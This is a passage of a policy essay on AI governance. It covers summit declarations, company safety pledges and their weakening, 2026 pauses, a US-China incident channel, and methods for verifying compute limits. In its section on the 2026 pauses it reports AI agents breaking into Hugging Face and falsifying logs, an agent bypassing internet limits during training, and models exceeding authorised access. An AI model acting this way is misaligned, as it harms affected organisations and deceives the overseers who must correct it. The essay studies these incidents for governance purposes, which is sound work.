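|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | To build a shared understanding of the risks and develop national policies | Meet again in 2024 | Nobody |
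| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | To work out when a model's risks become severe | Proposals for the next summit | Nobody |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US or Britain | To make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe | None | Nobody |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the US and China, and two organisations | To promote secure and trustworthy AI through voluntary projects | None | Nobody |

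The Seoul statement came closest to setting a target. If governments had agreed on the point at which a model becomes too dangerous, they could later have checked whether a given model had passed it. But the Paris summit adopted no such thresholds, and its hosts turned the discussion towards investment and access. By the New Delhi summit, the number of countries had tripled since Bletchley, but the text still required nothing measurable of them. Harstad's model of broad and shallow agreements predicts this, since any number of states can join an agreement that doesn't oblige them to do anything.

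A smaller group of governments at Bletchley, which did not include China, made a more practical agreement with leading developers that governments should help test new models before and after release. Five months later, Politico reported that Britain's AI Safety Institute had been unable to test most of the leading models before their release. British and American institutes did test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024. The companies therefore kept part of the promise, though late. It is hard to say how much, because nobody had specified which models it covered or how long the testers would have.

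In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The other is a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

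The panel cannot check compliance because it studies the technology, not the conduct of governments. It could still help governments cooperate, but Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest it would have to locate the danger quite precisely.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises of the Seoul summit came from companies. Sixteen developers from North America, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, explaining how it would assess severe risks and the thresholds at which it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

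METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of these frameworks. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, it counted 12, all from among the 20 Seoul signatories. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China were among those missing. The December 2025 update of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed 12. Companies that missed the deadline had apparently faced no penalty, and it no longer put pressure on them to comply.

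Some developers never signed. The best known is the Chinese company DeepSeek, although in December 2024 it joined separate safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance.

Counting published frameworks also checks only the easiest part of the promise. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It said it would publish a revised version within three months but took about six. A reader could count this as on time, late or somewhere in between, and under the Seoul text, no one has the job of deciding.

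The same problem arose when Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which included a promise to be open about how it assesses risk. Google replied that it was honouring them. The two sides disagreed about whether an "experimental" release counts as a release. A treaty committee could have settled that question quickly, but without one, each side kept its own reading.

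Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk. The arrangement works like the Paris Agreement's pledge-and-review system, but without even its limited outside review. A developer that sets a very high threshold can comply in full without changing how it builds its models.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Companies have been properly scored on how well they kept an older set of promises. In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models for dangerous behaviour, sharing information on risks, protecting unreleased models from theft and publicly reporting what their models can do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

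*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks each commitment into specific actions and gives companies credit for those with evidence in public documents.

| When the company signed | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13% |
| All | 16 | 53% |

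OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, because Wang and colleagues could only score what companies disclosed, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about security. The scores therefore don't distinguish companies that failed to act from those that failed to disclose what they did. Scores can also be too high, because a company may publish a good policy and ignore it. Wang and colleagues sensibly conclude that companies should disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that outsiders can verify.

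Most of the first seven signatories already tested their models and published reports on them, so their better scores may show only that they promised what they were already doing. Downs and colleagues found the same problem in treaties.

A promise is easier to judge when it includes a number. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, over four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Soon after, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything near that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Former staff brought this to light, much as defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

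### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made the best-known conditional promise in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required, and pledged to pause if a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

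| Are the safeguards adequate? | Does Anthropic have a significant lead? | Policy of 2023 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Continue | Continue |
| No | Yes | Pause | Pause |
| No | No | Pause | May continue |

Only the last row changed, but it matters most because the leading developers are usually close together. Suppose two companies each have a dangerous model they cannot yet make safe, and both follow the new rule. If neither is ahead, neither pauses. If one is six months ahead, it can pause until the other has nearly caught up, so its pause can last only about as long as its lead.

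Anthropic has a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops while the rest carry on, the most capable models may come from less careful companies, leaving the world no safer. Publishing a rule a company expects to keep is also more honest than publishing one it would abandon under pressure. OpenAI had reserved similar freedom in April 2025, saying it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

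Yet the change is also a clear case of time inconsistency. Anthropic made the promise when the dangerous levels seemed some way off, and weakened it as they came closer. Under these policies, two companies that would both prefer a joint pause still don't get one. Each would need to promise to stop if the other does, and have a way to check that the other has.

The new policy seems to conflict with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed. Signatories pledged not to develop a model whose risks exceed the threshold, with no exception for a company that has a close competitor. Anthropic might reply that each company defines its own thresholds. No one is responsible for deciding whether the policy breaks the pledge.

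### The pauses of 2026

Companies held back in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

In August OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training of new models for two weeks. Its own *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. At the end of August Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

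OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

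These steps cost money, and a company interested only in the next quarter's sales would probably not have taken all of them. They are the best evidence that companies do practice voluntary restraint. But each company decided what to pause, for how long and when the problem was solved, and outsiders could not verify most of this. The pauses also followed visible incidents, so it is unclear from the 2026 record whether companies would hold back without one.

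On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and pledged the same month to match that commitment.

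It is unclear whether either company has done so yet. The American inspectors at Votkinsk had rights under a treaty, but an evaluator invited by a company can see only what the company allows, unless a contract or law provides otherwise. The pledge's value will depend on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and whether they may publish unfavorable findings without permission.

### The White House Accord

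On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise safety, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

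The Accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is neither a treaty nor an act of Congress. It may have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, can act against a company that deceives them. A signatory that advertised its compliance while ignoring the Accord would run some risk. But the commission would have to show that the claim was false and that it mattered to customers, which would be difficult for a promise about internal controls.

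Still, the external auditor improves on the 2023 commitments because auditors can read internal records, whereas outsiders previously had to judge compliance from company websites. But financial auditors apply accounting standards written by others and face lawsuits if they approve false accounts. Without a common standard, an AI auditor can confirm only that a company follows its own rules.

A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, much as the Seoul signatories had promised. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to \$1 million for each violation. A company with \$20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than half an hour, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

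The law also lets each company decide what its framework contains. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law permits revisions like the one Anthropic made in February 2026. It does not allow a company to ignore its framework while continuing to advertise it.

### An incident channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round while Joe Biden was president. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

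The current US-China talks on AI began on 20 September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls, the most contentious subject between the two countries.

Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House a few days later. According to the American fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for incidents. China's State Council published almost the same words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both texts. The American version calls the technology "super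 intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version calls it AI and says "in November". These differences are trivial, and the matching texts are the firmest evidence of any agreement between the two governments on frontier AI.

The Chinese foreign ministry also said China and the US would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This could matter for AI, since a military would probably notice a serious AI-driven attack on its own networks before a civilian office did.

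Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the agreement on the incident channel leaves unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. Experts whom VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought the channel would likely be used if an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

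An agent that broke into a foreign database and did no damage would count under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. A low threshold would produce more warnings, including some about near misses, but each report would reveal something about the sender's systems. States face the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

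He also said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Without such rules, a government may have nothing to pass on. Even a willing company can be slow to understand what has happened, and a hotline between leaders cannot shorten that delay. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

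Bessent gave more detail about the plans in New York on 10 November, saying that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. If that happened, it would be the first practical exchange between the two governments on how to judge a model's safety. This was only his expectation, however, and the September texts do not mention testing.

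### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three accounts of what they agreed on AI came out of the meeting, some better supported by evidence than others.

China's official account is the most modest. In the Xinhua news agency's version, carried by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese government also said that both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The report noted that the United States had not yet published its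 own account.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement between Trump and Xi, but its evidence is an interview Trump gave to NBC. In the same interview, Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, says he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

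Trump announced guardrails, but it is not well established that China agreed to any. Xinhua's account does not mention them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that day that regulation could hamper innovation, a position hard to reconcile with new rules. The agreement on guardrails should count as unconfirmed until a text appears or Beijing describes it in similar terms.

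The claim about military AI came from Bessent. He told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This fits Xi's remark about human control, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

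This makes it weaker in form than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, although it covers much more. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. Without a minimum standard, an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds would count as involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in the VOA report that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

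It is also unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. The Korea Times interpreted the American fact sheet as referring to the Shenzhen summit. The presidents discussed AI there, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention a separate meeting of officials. If that conversation was the dialogue, the two governments did the minimum to meet their only deadline.

Relations had worsened again by early December. The US government warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier, and China called this a smear, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi were still due to meet in Miami later that month. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, had argued after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.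 He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. The strongest inspection systems in arms control also followed weaker ones, so a modest start is no reason to dismiss this channel, as long as both sides use it.

### Targets, checks and consequences

The table sorts the main promises by whether anyone could tell if they were kept, whether an outsider is responsible for checking, and what happens if they are broken.

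| Promise | Measurable target | Outside check | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Almost none | None | None |
| White House commitments, 2023 | In part | Independent researchers, from public documents | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments: publish a framework | Yes, by February 2025 | Independent researchers | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments: stop if risks are intolerable | Only the company's own thresholds | None guaranteed | None |
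| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Yes, once the terms are public | The evaluators themselves | None known |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | In part | An external auditor | None in law |
| US–China incident channel | No agreed threshold | None | None |
| Human control of military AI | None | None | None |
| California's law | Yes, but each company writes its own framework | The state attorney general | Up to \$1 million per violation |

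Only the California law has an entry of some substance in every column, and it binds companies, not countries. The promises that would matter most in a crisis are to stop building a dangerous model and to keep people in charge of military force, and their rows are among the emptiest. This is partly because these promises are the hardest to define and check, and partly because keeping them would require the greatest sacrifices.

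Most of the changes in 2026 were in the third column. Evaluators and auditors could give outsiders their first regular view inside the companies, even without penalties. Hoffman and colleagues' results on transparency and oversight in treaties are a reason for caution, although companies may respond differently from states because their customers, investors and staff can leave. But outsiders can put pressure on a company only if the evaluators are free to share their findings.

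## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

A government that restrained its own AI developers would want to know that rival countries were doing the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say it would need to find out where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and what the resulting systems can do. Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately with existing methods, but most of the technology for checking how an uncooperative state uses its chips is still experimental.

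### Why inspectors would count chips

Inspectors could check compliance by tracking AI chips, registering each new one at the factory and following it until its owner destroys it. Chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, so they are easier to track than trained models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy and hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all of the most advanced chips, and that three firms make the special memory they need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also discusses tracking other resources, but electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find.

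Proposed agreements often limit the number of operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Inspectors can convert such a limit into chips:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × seconds

Monthly inspections, which are frequent by nuclear standards, could miss an entire AI training run at a large site. The most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can realistically deliver 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1.3×10²² a year. At that rate, about 790 chips could complete the training in a year, 10,000 in 29 days and 100,000 in three days.

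An inventory also has to be very accurate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so 790 chips are roughly one in every 26,000. The number of chips that matters will also shrink as training methods improve. In the table, each year's improvements cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third. The last column shows how many chips inspectors would have to pick at random from a complete world register and check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

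| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for a year | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 790 | 76,000 |
| 1 | 3.3×10²⁴ | 260 | 230,000 |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁴ | 88 | 680,000 |
| 3 | 3.7×10²³ | 29 | 2 million |

The threefold rate is an assumption, but training has been getting more efficient. After one year, if the limit stayed at 10²⁵, a developer with 260 chips could build the system that negotiators had wanted to prevent without breaking the agreement. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Faster chips would further reduce the number needed.

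Random checks are much more efficient at a single site. If a data centre had 100,000 registered chips and 790 were missing, checking 380 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of discovering that some were missing. But these checks could not find chips that were never registered.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million can be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. At the speed assumed above, a million chips could complete more than a thousand training runs of 10²⁵ operations in a year, although they probably belong to many small owners. The first inventory is therefore the hardest, since few new chips could disappear if governments monitored the factories from then on.

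### Making the operations add up

Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is doing from its location alone. Baker and colleagues propose that operators declare both their chips and the work they do on them. Inspectors would then check that operators did the declared work, that this work followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there were no hidden chips. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so improving the others would achieve little.

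To check that the declared chips did nothing else, inspectors can use compute accounting, which resembles the balance that nuclear inspectors draw up for plutonium:

unexplained operations = operations the chips performed − operations the operator declared

A data centre with 10,000 of the chips described above can do about 1.3×10²⁶ operations a year. If inspectors' estimate of the chips' total use could be off by 8%, the operator could hide a training run of 10²⁵ operations within the error. With 100,000 chips, an error of 0.8% would be enough to hide the same run. Compute accounting therefore works better for enforcing high limits on training runs than low ones, and it gets harder as data centres grow.

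Inspectors can check that the declared work took place by rerunning random parts of it on a computer that both sides trust and comparing the results. The operator may be able to fake records that pass this test, and Baker and colleagues count better tests among the unsolved research problems.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six largely independent layers. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, though several depend on unfinished research.

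| Layer | What it observes | What else it could reveal | How ready it is | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip runs | The model itself, if the security fails | Limited versions are on sale | Design flaws, untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Models, data and training methods | Mostly designs on paper | Encryption, connections the taps cannot reach |
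| Physical sensors | Power or current that chips draw | How busy a site is, and when | Laboratory tests | Measurement error, disguised work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Trade and state secrets | Could start soon | A small or loyal workforce, intimidation |
| Interviews | What employees say when questioned | Trade and state secrets | Could start soon | Convincing lies |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted messages disclose | Secrets unrelated to AI | Already in use | Secrecy, evidence that other states cannot check |

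In the first layer, chips would record their own work. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could log each job and sign the log so that any change could be detected. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data and see only the result, so an inspector could learn that a model had passed a test without seeing the model. Nvidia already offers a version of confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, considers it usable at limited scale for work that is not very sensitive.

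Security features built into chips are unlikely to stop a determined government. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such features made by Intel and its rival AMD. Software updates usually can't fix a flaw in the hardware, so the owner may have to replace the chip. At \$30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost \$120 billion. The United States and China would also each have to trust security features in chips that the other side had designed or made.

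Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can inspect a simple device more easily than an AI chip and can attach it to chips already in use. Network taps would record a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors would compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust, but the design is still schematic. Tapping every connection between chips would be harder, because manufacturers often build the connection hardware into the same package as the chip.

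Sensors reveal much less about a model, and recent tests of them have been promising. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector learned to recognize permitted work (idling and running a finished model) and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

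At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although an estimate based on one alarm is very uncertain. Inspectors could reduce the problem by responding only when many chips raise the alarm together, as they would during a large training run. Kimpson's test used a small model and did not include an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector. The check can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like.

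Two other 2026 tests cited by Kimpson used detectors that had learned from examples of AI training. The detectors were 97% and 98% accurate in ordinary conditions, but detection fell to 43% for some disguises that were not among the examples. The contrast suggests that inspectors should look for departures from declared work rather than try to anticipate every kind of cheating.

### Relying on people to talk

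Methods that rely on people need no new technology and can uncover attempts to defeat the other checks. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers, any of whom might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 95% if 300 people know and 26% if 30 know. A government could therefore protect a secret project by keeping it small and choosing loyal staff, and AI systems that take over engineering work would make this easier. Some people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centre.

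Pay and protection can make people more willing to report violations. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme that pays people who report financial violations 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one 2016 case, three whistleblowers shared \$83 million after their information led to a \$415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch. But an employee in an authoritarian country might risk prison or worse, and a reward is of little use to someone who cannot leave. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet staff in person, so that an employer cannot simply block contact.

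Inspectors could also interview staff who don't want to report anything and look for inconsistencies in their answers. How well this works depends on how convincingly people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing a source. Smaller countries might accept not seeing the evidence if they expected the United States and China to watch each other closely. They would have less reason for confidence if the two powers agreed to overlook each other's violations.

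### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and has a larger cooling plant than a building of its size normally would. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

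How useful satellites are therefore depends on the limit states choose. Four of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set a firm cap on the number of operations used in training, with caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

| Limit on training operations | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Could satellites find them at one site? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 | Almost certainly not |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | Probably not |
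| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | Probably, unless someone hid the site well |

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But concealment makes sites of any size harder to find, and they think inspectors could not fully rule out even a hidden site with 100,000 chips.

Electricity records have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts is noticeable, but the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulations, using power data alone. Wasil and colleagues suggest adding customs and financial records. If a country imported far more chips than its declared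 data centres needed, inspectors would have reason to ask where the rest had gone.

Because all these signs weaken as sites get smaller, Scher and Thiergart recommend relying mainly on tracking chips through the supply chain. Satellite images and power data can help inspectors decide which sites to visit.

### Inspections and location checks

The United States already has reason to develop such checks, because smugglers try to evade its restrictions on exports of advanced chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that the country could introduce within about a year. It rates visits to data centres as highly effective but costly. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with their records and examine a random sample of the chips.

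An American criminal case from 2026 shows how people could deceive inspectors. Prosecutors accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included replacing the missing hardware with non-working replicas that carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should verify who is accompanying them and test whether the machines work. Video inspections are cheaper, but people can stage them or fake the footage with AI.

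Inspectors could also ask an owner to return particular chips at short notice, which would be difficult for anyone who had secretly resold them. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

Another method checks a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a trusted server. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

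Each chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a well-resourced attacker. A chip stored in a warehouse cannot reply, so location checks still need shipping records and occasional visits.

The main obstacle to a full hardware inventory may be that no international body can demand one. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) matches 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency with possible uses for AI, and it rates detailed hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now for this reason. It rates a public database of company announcements, research papers and shipping data as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Such a database would help inspectors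 spot inconsistencies but could not establish that a state was complying.

### Testing what a system can do

A complete record of a country's chips would still not show how dangerous its models were. Evaluators would have to test the models, and a developer could try to pass by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Secure hardware could help by confirming that the tested model is the one in use. The evaluators would also need to protect the developer's secrets, and the developer should not see the test questions in advance, because it could prepare the model for them.

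Some of these checks already work between parties that trust each other. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology, the UK government's AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations without exposing confidential material. For rival states, Baker and colleagues propose a small computing centre that both sides guard. The developer would control what information left the building, and the other state would control the machines inside. Outside evaluators could then run tests on site and leave with little more than the results.

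The tests may be the weaker part. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, published in 2026, AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, employs both authors and favours an international halt to advanced AI, so it has a reason to stress this problem. But the problem would also affect an agreement that allowed development to continue, because a model could pass the tests and still have dangerous abilities.

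A test before release can also go out of date, because models can gain abilities without new training when they use more computation to work through a question. An agreement would need repeated tests and might also need to limit or monitor how developers run finished models.

### What carries over from nuclear inspections

Baker compared the likely obstacles to AI inspections with those nuclear inspectors faced. Governments might not want to disclose where their data centres are, but nearly every state has disclosed the locations of its nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less.

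Baker concluded that states could reduce the foreseeable difficulties to a level they had managed before. To do so, they would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an early inspection system that they could strengthen later. The recent tests and pilots are steps towards such checks, but no international inspection system for AI exists yet.

Chips have some advantages over nuclear material for verification. Each can carry a unique number and, with suitable hardware, transmit its location. Chips also become outdated within years, so a stockpile missed by the first inventory would gradually lose value if its owner could not replace it.

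However, unlike nuclear material, a stored chip gives off nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that someone standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools.

The number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. An AI violation is also harder to undo if it is detected late. Inspectors can recover stolen plutonium, but once a developer has copied a forbidden model, they may never find every copy. AI inspections therefore need to detect a violation during training, and preferably before it starts.

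### Can cheats spread the work out?

Sceptics point out that a state could split a large training run among many small sites. Scher and Thiergart accept that sites with around 5,000 chips each might be able to work together this way, and that inspectors may therefore have to watch fairly small sites. They expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres unless an agreement gives developers a reason to hide them.

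Tracking individual chips is only a partial answer, because it can show that a chip is missing but not whether it sits alone or with thousands of others. Limiting the connections between groups of chips could also help. Chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data, but a finished model needs to send users only text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allow the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could then serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run. This would require only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code.

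Neither method helps much if training becomes efficient enough to produce a dangerous model on a small group of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the number of chips needed falls. Baker and colleagues also accept that no agreement could permanently stop a given capability from spreading. They see monitoring as a way to learn about the newest capabilities early and prepare defences before those capabilities become widespread. Governments could gain more time by also restricting chip production or some research on algorithms, but that would be costly and would affect many harmless projects.

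### Secrets and abuse

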